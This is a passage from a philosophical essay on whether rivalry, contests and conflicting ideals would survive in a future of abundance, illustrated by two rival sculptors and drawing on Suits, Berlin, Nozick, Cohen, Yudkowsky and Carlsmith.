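Whether they were right to mind depends on what made the building valuable. In *Games and the Good*, a 2006 pair of papers with Tasioulas, Thomas Hurka gives a reason to think they hadn't lost much. He holds that two parts of Suits's analysis, the goal and the restrictive rules, make success in a game difficult, and that succeeding at something difficult is good in itself. The players' attitude to the rules adds a further good, because they choose the activity partly for its difficulty and so value it for the property that makes it good. A ball in a hole is worth nothing, so all the value is in the process of getting it there.

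Difficulty alone doesn't explain why achievements matter. Ana could make sculpting much harder by wearing oven gloves, but nobody would think this made her work a greater achievement. John Tasioulas, replying to Hurka, contends that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. On his view, utopians would keep much of what matters even if their games were easy. An ambitious sculptor might feel that this preserves the wrong good, because she would rather spend a hard year producing one good bronze than a pleasant year messing about with clay. *Games and the Good Life*, a later article, defends a view that includes both play and achievement.

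Nor does Hurka's argument require a rival, since someone who wanted only difficulty could get it from a crossword or a well-designed machine.

Yudkowsky makes fun of the idea that games could fill an automated future. Because computer games take effort, he says, someone will write programs to play the difficult parts, and people will end up staring at a screen showing that they have won. The joke relies on treating a game as a way to get points. He concludes that people need goals that are good to pursue as well as good to reach. In a race, he thinks, it matters that the other runners are real, that you could lose, that you run with your own strength and will, and that you are there to experience it. All of these conditions could hold in a world of plenty, but none would be guaranteed once runners could have their legs rebuilt.

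### Whether anything would be at stake

Someone may object that contests like this have no real stakes. If Ana competes for the sake of striving, she doesn't need the prize, so it makes no difference to her whether she gets it. Her striving is then a kind of pretence, because she acts as though the result matters to her when it doesn't.

A passage from *The Grasshopper*, reprinted in Broadview Press' *Philosophizing About Games*, describes two travellers going to a place called C. One wants to hear a concert there. The other is racing an opponent to C and avoids the convenient route through B. The concertgoer can't see why it should matter who arrives first, since neither racer wants to be at C. The racer asks why he wants to hear the concert, and he says that he likes concerts. The racer replies that he likes getting to C before his opponent without passing through B. His reason seems as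 good as the concertgoer's, since neither man *needs* to do what he is doing.

The objector may have confused Ana's reason for entering a contest with what she wants once she is in it. A family might play a board game to pass a wet evening and end up with two of them not speaking. They started playing to have something to do, but they could only enjoy trying if each came to want to win. That desire was real enough for the loser to be upset, and the stakes, though small, were real too.

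Ana's rivalry also differs from that evening. She already wanted to be better than Ben, and strove because of that rather than to have something to do. So the objection hardly applies to her. It applies more to the artificial purposes that Bostrom recommends to people who have no such wish, though even someone who takes up golf for something to do may care about it very much after a few years.

A plastic utopia could do more than abundance to weaken the stakes of a contest. If Ana could take a pill after the announcement and feel fine, losing would deprive her only of first place. She might find it harder to care beforehand about a disappointment she could cancel. Contestants could agree not to take the pill for a year, much as golfers agree not to use their hands, but they could easily break the agreement in private.

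Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia would not apply, which is Alexander's favourite idea in the book. If a climber fell into a crevasse in such a zone, no machine would rescue her, so the danger would be real even though she had chosen it. But she might shout that she had changed her mind, and Alexander asks whether the law should allow zones where nobody would come. If the rules let her call for help, the danger would again become a test of how long she could put off calling. Ana doesn't need such a zone, since the worst Ben can do to her is make a better sculpture.

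Alexander also doubts that sport would survive perfect knowledge. If scientists understood genes and training completely, a computer could tell each weightlifter exactly how much she would lift next year, and the winner would be whoever missed the fewest training sessions. People with engineered or robotic bodies would spend their time arguing over which advantages were unfair. The point about fairness seems serious to me, because in a plastic world a person's talent is one more thing she could have chosen differently. The point about prediction is weaker, because people who record a football match avoid hearing the score and still enjoy watching, although the result is already fixed. Ana and Ben could likewise choose not to ask the computer who will win. Sculpture is also harder to predict than weightlifting, at least while the judges are people.

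### Whose concerns measure the loss

So far we have checked the future against Ana's concerns. The economist Robin Hanson objects to this approach. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he complains that Bostrom asks what would satisfy people much like himself, left-leaning academics in rich Western societies. People from past civilisations would find little in Bostrom's book about honour, having descendants as numerous as the stars, or the pleasure of hearing conquered peoples lament. Hanson expects future cultures to differ from ours at least as much as past ones did.

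A conqueror might judge a peaceful utopia very poor. An actor pretending to lament would not satisfy him, so his concern would fail the first test. Few readers will think the world should supply him with victims. So we can't judge a future by a concern merely because somebody now has it, which supports premise (5). But readers who dismiss the conqueror are relying on their own present concerns, and he could object to those in the same way.

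People's attachment to purpose may be less permanent than Bostrom assumes. Another reviewer notes that some Eastern cultures discourage this attachment, and thinks Bostrom should have given that more weight. The reviewer expects that his own feelings about having a purpose would change greatly over a life of millions of years. Arena Magazine likewise finds it odd that the book fills a plastic world with people who are still recognisably human, since anyone who lived to see such a world would want to change. If these critics are right, the tests of retention might check for things that those people would have outgrown.

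The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a reason not to leave the question entirely to one's successors. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he argues that people have reason to keep particular valuable things that exist, not just to bring about as much value as possible. If someone destroys a good thing and replaces it with a somewhat better one, the total value rises, but there is still something to regret. Cohen doesn't say that people should never make such exchanges, and he doesn't want to conserve injustice, because it isn't valuable. He also thinks people can reasonably cherish a thing because of their own history with it, as he did an old pencil eraser.

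Ana's ten years with Ben seem a good candidate for this kind of loyalty. If someone offered her a rival from the next town, she could agree that he would teach her more and still not want to swap. Cohen's view also conflicts with premise (5), at least for people who already have something to lose. A thing can be valuable and irreplaceable, and its disappearance therefore a loss, even if an idealised Ana would be content with its successor.

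Yudkowsky's *Eutopia is Scary* warns against trusting that sense of loss too far. He argues that a really good future would disturb people from the present *because* it was better. Benjamin Franklin, brought to the twenty-first century, might agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. In the sixteenth century people set cats on fire for entertainment, and a spectator from that time might think we had lost something by giving it up.

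Yudkowsky doesn't infer that a future must be good because it is shocking. He says most possible changes would make things worse, and he finds "I shock you therefore I'm right" an extremely annoying argument. His claim is compatible with Cohen's, since Franklin could be shocked by a better world and still be right that something valuable had been lost. But if Ana feels that a world without rivals would be dreadful, she can't tell from that feeling alone whether she is like Cohen with his eraser or like the man who misses the burning cats. To find out, she would have to say what is good about rivalry.

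As an experiment on himself, Yudkowsky also invented a fictional world meant to be better than ours and to make him feel out of place. He included any arguably good idea he thought of that offended him, such as abolishing science textbooks so that people could have the fun of discovery. To his surprise, he began to find this world attractive. He started to think that personal competition might be a legitimate motive, although he would once have called it a zero-sum game and been morally aghast. He wondered whether his older, more reassuring picture of the future had appealed to him mainly because he lived in constant danger, and would suit people less well once they were no longer frightened.

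This is only one man's report, and he warns that imagining a better world in detail can be seductive. It still counts against step (4), that rivalry would not survive idealisation, because Yudkowsky became more tolerant of rivalry when he imagined people who were safe. Someone who depends on other people for food or protection may find competition ugly because the loser could starve, and may not object to it when nobody can.

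Neither he nor Cohen shows that people who have never had rivals are missing anything. Cohen's argument gives Ana and Ben a reason to keep their rivalry going, and gives the town a reason not to abolish its prize for something slightly better. But it gives no reason to start a rivalry where none exists, so it would not apply to people three hundred years from now who were absorbed in their work, fond of one another, and had never wanted to be first at anything.

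## Whether room for many ways of life makes a future richer or poorer

So far Ana and Ben have agreed about what makes a sculpture good, and each has wanted to make the better one. Suppose that some years after workshops become plentiful, Ben decides that statues of people are vain and starts carving only plain stone shapes. He might want only to live this way himself, or he might want to live in a town that has no statues of people, or he might want nobody anywhere to make them.

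More stone is enough for Ben if he only wants to carve it himself. If he wants a town without statues, he and Ana can't both get what they want in the same square, but a second town would satisfy them both. If he wants nobody anywhere to make statues of people, he and Ana are rivals wherever they live, even if neither cares who is the better sculptor.

The first two ideals are no problem for a value-diverse future. The third is a problem both for that future and for the dissolution argument, because this kind of conflict doesn't come from a shortage of producible goods.

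### Goods that cannot be combined

In an address that The New York Review of Books published in 1988, Isaiah Berlin describes how reading Machiavelli shook his early belief that all true values must fit together. Machiavelli admired the bold and proud citizens who had built Rome. He didn't condemn the Christian virtues of humility and acceptance of suffering, but he pointed out that people who practised them would never build such a state. Berlin came to think that many good ends conflict in this way, such as strict justice and mercy, or spontaneity and careful planning. He considers this a conceptual truth, so "every choice may entail an irreparable loss." He argues that anyone who promises a perfect world in which all these values are in harmony must be using the names of those values to mean something else.

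Berlin had already argued in *Positive versus Negative Liberty* that justice can conflict with generosity, and loyalty to the public with loyalty to one's friends. Some of his examples depend on scarcity more than others. In the 1988 address he mentions an artist who creates a masterpiece while his family sinks into squalor. In a world of plenty the family would have a warm house, though he might still spend very little time with them. Berlin also says that society may have to limit liberty to feed the hungry, which it wouldn't need to do if there were enough food. But a judge could not pass a sentence that was both strictly just and merciful, however wealthy the society.

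Nobody can be both a proud Roman and a humble Christian, but a large enough world can have a region for each. Both ways of life then exist, although each person still misses one of them. In an interview, Krauze and Berlin (1983) discuss whether the imagination of a Homer could coexist with that of a civilised philosopher. Berlin can't imagine how it could, but perhaps the two could exist in separate star systems. Separation doesn't preserve everything, since Romans who had promised to leave the Christians alone would have to give up much of what made them Romans.

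Berlin's kind of loss doesn't require a rival, because a woman alone on an island would still have to choose between planning her days and following her impulses. So his pluralism gives little direct support to the heroic view, but it does count against the hope that people who thought well enough would all arrive at one ideal. Berlin, like Hampshire, expects people to keep disagreeing even after they have reflected.

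He also doubts that we should want everyone to agree. If a whole society accepted the same goals, he says, its only problems would be technical ones about how to reach them, and there would be no role left for people's moral, spiritual and aesthetic imagination. This seems exaggerated, since two sculptors who agree completely that a figure should be lifelike can still disagree about how its left hand should look.

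### What abundance may bring into the open

The Forethought essay *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that people will disagree more about what to aim for once they have plenty of the things that are useful for almost any purpose. Suppose two groups each list the improvements they want, in order of priority. Both lists start with curing the easily curable diseases and then ending extreme poverty. Further down, the lists differ, and eventually the next step towards one group's ideal future rules out the other's.

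People also have practical reasons to conform. The essay describes how the Mormon Church, under intense pressure from the United States government to end polygamy, changed its position in 1890 after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. If people had plenty and no longer depended on their neighbours for trade, they would face less pressure to conform, and some of the agreement that pressure had produced might disappear.

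Reflection could widen the differences too. Forethought compares people today to walkers who have set out from the same spot and gone ten metres. They are still close together whatever direction each has taken, but that doesn't show how close they will be after 100 miles. Two people whose straight paths differ by one degree are about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. People in a technologically advanced world could also choose different advisers and alter their own minds, so their paths might be far from parallel.

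The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing draws people's values together. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that something could, since there may be truths about value that careful thinkers would discover. But it expects such truths to strike most people as strange, so people might learn them without caring, or avoid learning them in case they started to care. If there are no such truths, people will reflect from different starting points and by different procedures, and Carlsmith has already given reasons to doubt that those procedures lead to the same values.

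Two people who became utilitarians and counted only pleasure could still want very different futures, because they might disagree about which experiences are most pleasant and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Nobody has had to settle these questions while there was obvious suffering to relieve, such as headaches.

This reverses an important part of the dissolution argument. According to premise (1), rivalry exists largely because goods are scarce, but if Forethought is right, a lot of *agreement* exists for the same reason. Ana and Ben could sit for years on a committee to mend the town hall roof without discovering that they disagree about which statues should stand inside. Premise (1) might therefore be true today and false in a world of plenty, where most of the remaining rivalry would have other causes.

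Room for many ways of life also weakens the claim that a future without rivalry would be poorer. People who had everything they needed would still have serious things to disagree about, perhaps more than they do now. But disagreement makes them rivals only if their ideals require the same place or forbid each other.

### Wants that never run out

If people soon have all they want for themselves, they may spend the rest on other people or on their ideals, which would leave plenty of room for compromise. Forethought sees some merit in this argument but lists several selfish wants that could never be fully satisfied. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss would be twice as good as 1,000. Another person might collect galaxies, or want more and more shrines to their own image. Others, like Bostrom's billionaires with their yachts, might want more than a rival has.

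The essay also looks at how much billionaires give away now. Together they own about $16 trillion. If this earns 5% a year after inflation, they could spend $800 billion a year without touching their capital, but they give away only about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that income. Forethought regards this as weak evidence that far greater wealth won't make people much more generous. The evidence does seem weak, because a person who reinvests the money today may give it away later or leave it to charity. But the figures do suggest that people can have more than they could possibly need and still want more.

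People who want different things can still trade. The essay's example is a multi-millionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can buy most of them with only a small part of the world's wealth, because nearly everyone else would rather have his money. Groups in space might similarly trade nearby stars for distant ones, or resources now for resources later. They might also find projects that satisfy both sides. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could together create a society whose members were both blissful and wise.

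How much two groups can gain from trade depends on how quickly each side's wants are satisfied. Suppose there are a billion galaxies. If one group needs a single galaxy and the other wants as many as possible, the first can have everything it wants and the second can have 99.9999999% of the total. If both want as many as possible, and neither values what the other does with its share, then one can gain only if the other loses. If each group mainly wants more galaxies than the other, at most one can succeed, however many galaxies there are.

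People with similar ideals may therefore find it harder to trade than people whose ideals have little in common. Forethought imagines two people who both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, and a third who cares about the environment. Each worshipper has more to gain from a deal with the environmentalist than from a deal with the other worshipper. Similarly, Ana could easily reach a deal with someone who only wanted to protect the marshes, but a deal with Ben is harder because he wants the same squares for a different kind of stone.

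William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once thought that if humanity survived, the expected value of the future was less than 1% of what it might be. Expected value is an average over possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. After working through these arguments, his rough estimate is 5% to 10%.

A future could be far better than the present and still fall a long way short of the best possible one, so the figure is less bleak than it sounds. It also depends on the assumption that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Someone who wanted only one peaceful galaxy might rate the same future close to the best if it contained one.

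### Threats

Someone who knows what another person cares about can offer it in a trade, but can also threaten it. Forethought gives the example of one person who cares a great deal about animals and another who doesn't care about them at all. The second threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless the first hands over some resources. Whether or not the animal lover gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if the other person had never existed.

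A few such threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out, especially if suffering is worse than happiness is good, or easier to produce. People with scruples might also lose most of their resources to people without them. Laws could help, but Forethought isn't sure that groups with different values would agree on laws that reliably prevented threats, and it says it hasn't studied the subject closely.

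Ben is more vulnerable to threats the more people his ideal covers. If he only wants to carve plain stone himself, Ana gains no leverage over him by making figures. If he wants nobody to make them, she could threaten to make thousands. Scarcity used to protect him, because she could never have afforded the bronze.

### Letting people leave

Many of these problems would be less serious if people who disagreed lived apart. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks what would happen if anyone could imagine a world and live in it. Everyone else in that world would have the same power and could leave for worlds of their own. He calls a world stable if nobody in it can imagine another that they would rather live in and that would also last.

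Nobody could be an absolute monarch in a stable world, because the subjects would be better off without the monarch and would all leave together. Nozick notes that someone could avoid this by imagining subjects who want most of all to be slaves, so he forbids people to imagine inhabitants who are bound to want to live in the world imagined for them. Groups would compete for the people they wanted, so he expects each person's share to match what their presence adds to the group, unless everyone there accepts another rule.

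Nozick also says that a stable world will contain people with many different talents who enjoy one another's abilities, rather than narcissists who compete for first place "along the same dimensions." He offers only an intuitive argument, but we can fill in part of it. Suppose ten sculptors live together, and each will stay only while someone ranks below them. The tenth leaves. The ninth is now at the bottom, so she leaves too, and so on until only the best sculptor remains, with no one ranked below her.

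This seems right for people who care only about their rank. But contests wouldn't necessarily disappear, because people who enjoy competing, as Ana and Ben do, have a reason to stay even when they lose. Clara, the weaker sculptor, who usually does worse by competing, would be free to leave. Under the framework, the contests that make their losers miserable would probably end, and many of the others would continue.

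For the actual world, Nozick proposes a wide range of communities that people can join if the members accept them, and leave when they wish. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He thinks utopia will be a "framework for utopias", in which no one can impose their vision on anyone else.

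He knows that real communities would differ from his model in important ways. People can't create ideal neighbours at will, moving costs money, and communities can harm one another. Some would also try to keep their members from learning about the alternatives. Abundance might remove the cost of moving, but not the other problems. A child raised to believe that everyone outside the community is wicked isn't free to leave in any useful sense, even if travel is free.

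### A world for each person

In the discussion of Wei Dai's worries about moral reflection, one commenter suggested that a powerful AI system could build every person a private utopia, as isolated from the others as that person wished. People who wanted the same things could live together. The commenter offered this as a minimum we might reasonably hope for, and thought a better arrangement could well exist.

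To prevent people from interfering in one another's worlds, the commenter proposed two rounds of bargaining. In the first, the system treats each person as though everybody else's experiences were already exactly as that person would like. Suppose only Ana and Ben take part, and let *u*(*b*, *a*) be Ben's satisfaction when he lives life *b* and she lives life *a*. For the first round the system replaces this with

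*u**(*b*) = the highest value of *u*(*b*, *a*) for any life *a* that Ana could live

If Ben would get 10 from a life of plain stone but lose 4 if Ana makes figures, the first round counts his life as worth 10 whatever she does. His objection therefore has no influence, and each of them gets the life they want. In the second round their real wishes count again, but either can fall back on the result of the first. Ben's life is worth only 6 to him if Ana makes figures, so he has a reason to offer her something to stop. If she cares about her figures more than anything he can offer, she keeps them. But if they are only a passing interest, and she has always hated the idea of his brass band, she can give up the figures in return for him giving up the band, and both will be happier.

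The rule favours people whose wishes mostly concern their own lives, as the commenter intends. A majority might find what some people do in private disgusting and want it stopped everywhere. The commenter would rather put up with distasteful things far away than let others control the commenter's own life. If Ben believes that figures are wrong everywhere, he won't think the rule is neutral, because it starts by ignoring that belief.

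Wei Dai objected that competition for status makes up a huge part of people's lives, so it isn't clear how isolated worlds would work. The commenter replied that each world could contain as many new people as its owner wanted, but copying an existing person would require that person's consent. If Ben refused, Ana would have to make do with a rival the system created for her.

Such a rival might not be much use to her. If the system designed him to please her, he would probably be very good and lose narrowly, and she would soon wonder whether the close results were arranged. She could ask for a rival with ideas of his own and a real chance of winning, but he would then be a person like Ben, who might tire of sculpture and want to live somewhere else. The qualities that made him a better rival would also strengthen his claim not to belong to her private world.

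Wei Dai also feared that people would create enemies to punish, or inferiors to rule. The commenter conceded that people could create others of low status to lord it over, and that this might be bad, but still preferred it to human extinction. Under the proposal, these new people would have no place in the bargaining, so they would depend on the kindness of those who did. Nozick predicts that "no one will choose to be a queen bee", because people get more from living among their equals. That may be true of most people, but Bostrom takes the wish for lower-ranking newcomers seriously enough to consider creating them, and just a few owners could produce a great many unhappy subjects.

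There is also a more general disagreement about how to measure the value of such a future. Wei Dai guessed that a utilitarian would place it about midway between extinction and the ideal on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value by the same amount. If extinction scored 1 and the ideal scored a trillion, midway would be a million, which is a millionth of the ideal. The commenter replied that hardly anyone is a utilitarian. They disagreed about whether a future could be nearly worthless if the people in it had what they wanted, not about what the private worlds would contain.

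### Three futures for Ana and Ben

We can now compare three ways Ana and Ben's disagreement about statues might turn out, assuming they have plenty of everything in each.

In the first, they talk it over for years, and Ana comes to share Ben's love of plain stone. Nobody makes figures any more. The present Ana would call this a loss, but the later Ana would not. If the later Ana's view is the one Ana would reach after idealisation, then by premise (5) the future lacks nothing. Berlin would presumably say that something valuable had been lost, whether or not anyone missed it.

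Rivalry could easily survive in this future. Ana and Ben both want to make the best plain stone carvings, as they both once wanted to make the best figures, and they can't both succeed. Two people can compete to be better at something only if they agree to some extent about what is good. Reflection that brought everyone's ideals together would end conflict over what is good, but it might start conflict over who is best.

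In the second future they move to separate worlds. Ana fills her squares with figures, and Ben allows none in his. Each town is closer to its founder's ideal than a shared town could be, and both kinds of sculpture exist. Ana no longer has Ben to compete with. Whether that makes her future poorer by her own idealised measure depends on whether she would still want to compete with him after reflection. Ben has all he wants, unless he thinks figures are vain and wrong everywhere, in which case he will feel that he has abandoned Ana's world to them.

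Separation might also harm Ben in a way he couldn't notice. He changed his mind about sculpture while he lived among people who disagreed with him. In a town where everyone admires plain stone, he may never have a reason to change it again. This does him no harm if he is right about sculpture, but if he is wrong, he has given up his best chance of finding out.

In the third future, Ana and Ben stay in the same town and go on disagreeing. The council puts figures in some squares and plain stone in others, and everyone thinks the town would look better if the other side had lost. Ana and Ben would both find it less attractive than their own separate towns. Berlin recommends compromises of this sort, which leave an uneasy balance that constantly needs repair. When his interviewer remarked that this was not glorious enough for people, he agreed. But in this future Ana and Ben still have arguments,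 with opponents whom nobody designed.

Ana might well prefer it for that reason. The future would be much better if she and Ben could leave whenever they liked, since losing a vote is easier to bear when you could soon have a town of your own. Extra room can therefore improve people's lives even if they never use it. But if Ben leaves, Ana will have everything that anyone can produce and no rival, which is a loss on her measure. The only sure way to prevent that would be to stop him from going, which would make their world what Nozick calls an "east-berlin", a world that people are not free to leave.

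### Whether diversity would last

These arrangements all depend on people leaving one another enough room. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, Carlsmith asks whether people with good values could compete successfully with others over the very long term. Some kinds of competition are bad for everyone, such as a race into space in which each side wastes resources to get ahead. The racers would all rather slow down, so they have a reason to reach an agreement.

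Carlsmith worries more about what he calls "locust-like" values, which aim only at growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted galaxies for some further purpose, even a machine that wanted to turn them into paper clips, would be reluctant to do that and might fall behind. Nobody can persuade a locust to slow down, because by its own standards it isn't wasting anything. Schwitzgebel's fast-breeding lineages could become like locusts if those that valued expansion for its own sake kept outgrowing the others.

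Less extreme values could also put people at a disadvantage. They might spend resources on protecting the frail, stop to think before expanding, or refuse to lie. Someone who didn't care about these things could pull ahead.

One remedy is to prevent anyone from creating locusts, or to limit how far groups can expand and how many weapons they can build. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. The authority that kept locusts out might turn into a tyranny or stop all change. He still thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this control. When an audience member suggested allowing all values except the locusts', he said this would help if no other values had a similar advantage, but that one would have to check.

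A reader of the talk was less worried, arguing that territory in space is probably easier to defend than to attack. The reader put the chance of this at about 80% and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked would reduce the expected value of the future by only about 20%. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about space warfare, which nobody has tried. And 20% is a lot to lose if preventing the loss is at all feasible.

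Even a future designed to have room for many ways of life can't have room for all of them, because some consist partly of taking room from other people. Nozick's framework has the same limit on a smaller scale, since somebody has to stop communities from locking their members in. Whoever does this must be stronger than any of the communities, whose members will have to hope that the enforcer never uses that strength to impose its own views on how they live.

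A locust world would have plenty of contests. Carlsmith doesn't assume that it would be worthless, because its inhabitants would need intelligence, would keep inventing things and might be conscious. It could even be as varied as an ecosystem. Life there would not be too easy for defenders of the heroic view, so if they still wouldn't want this future, they must want more than struggle and victory. They probably also want competitors who care about something besides growth, as Ana and Ben care about sculpture.
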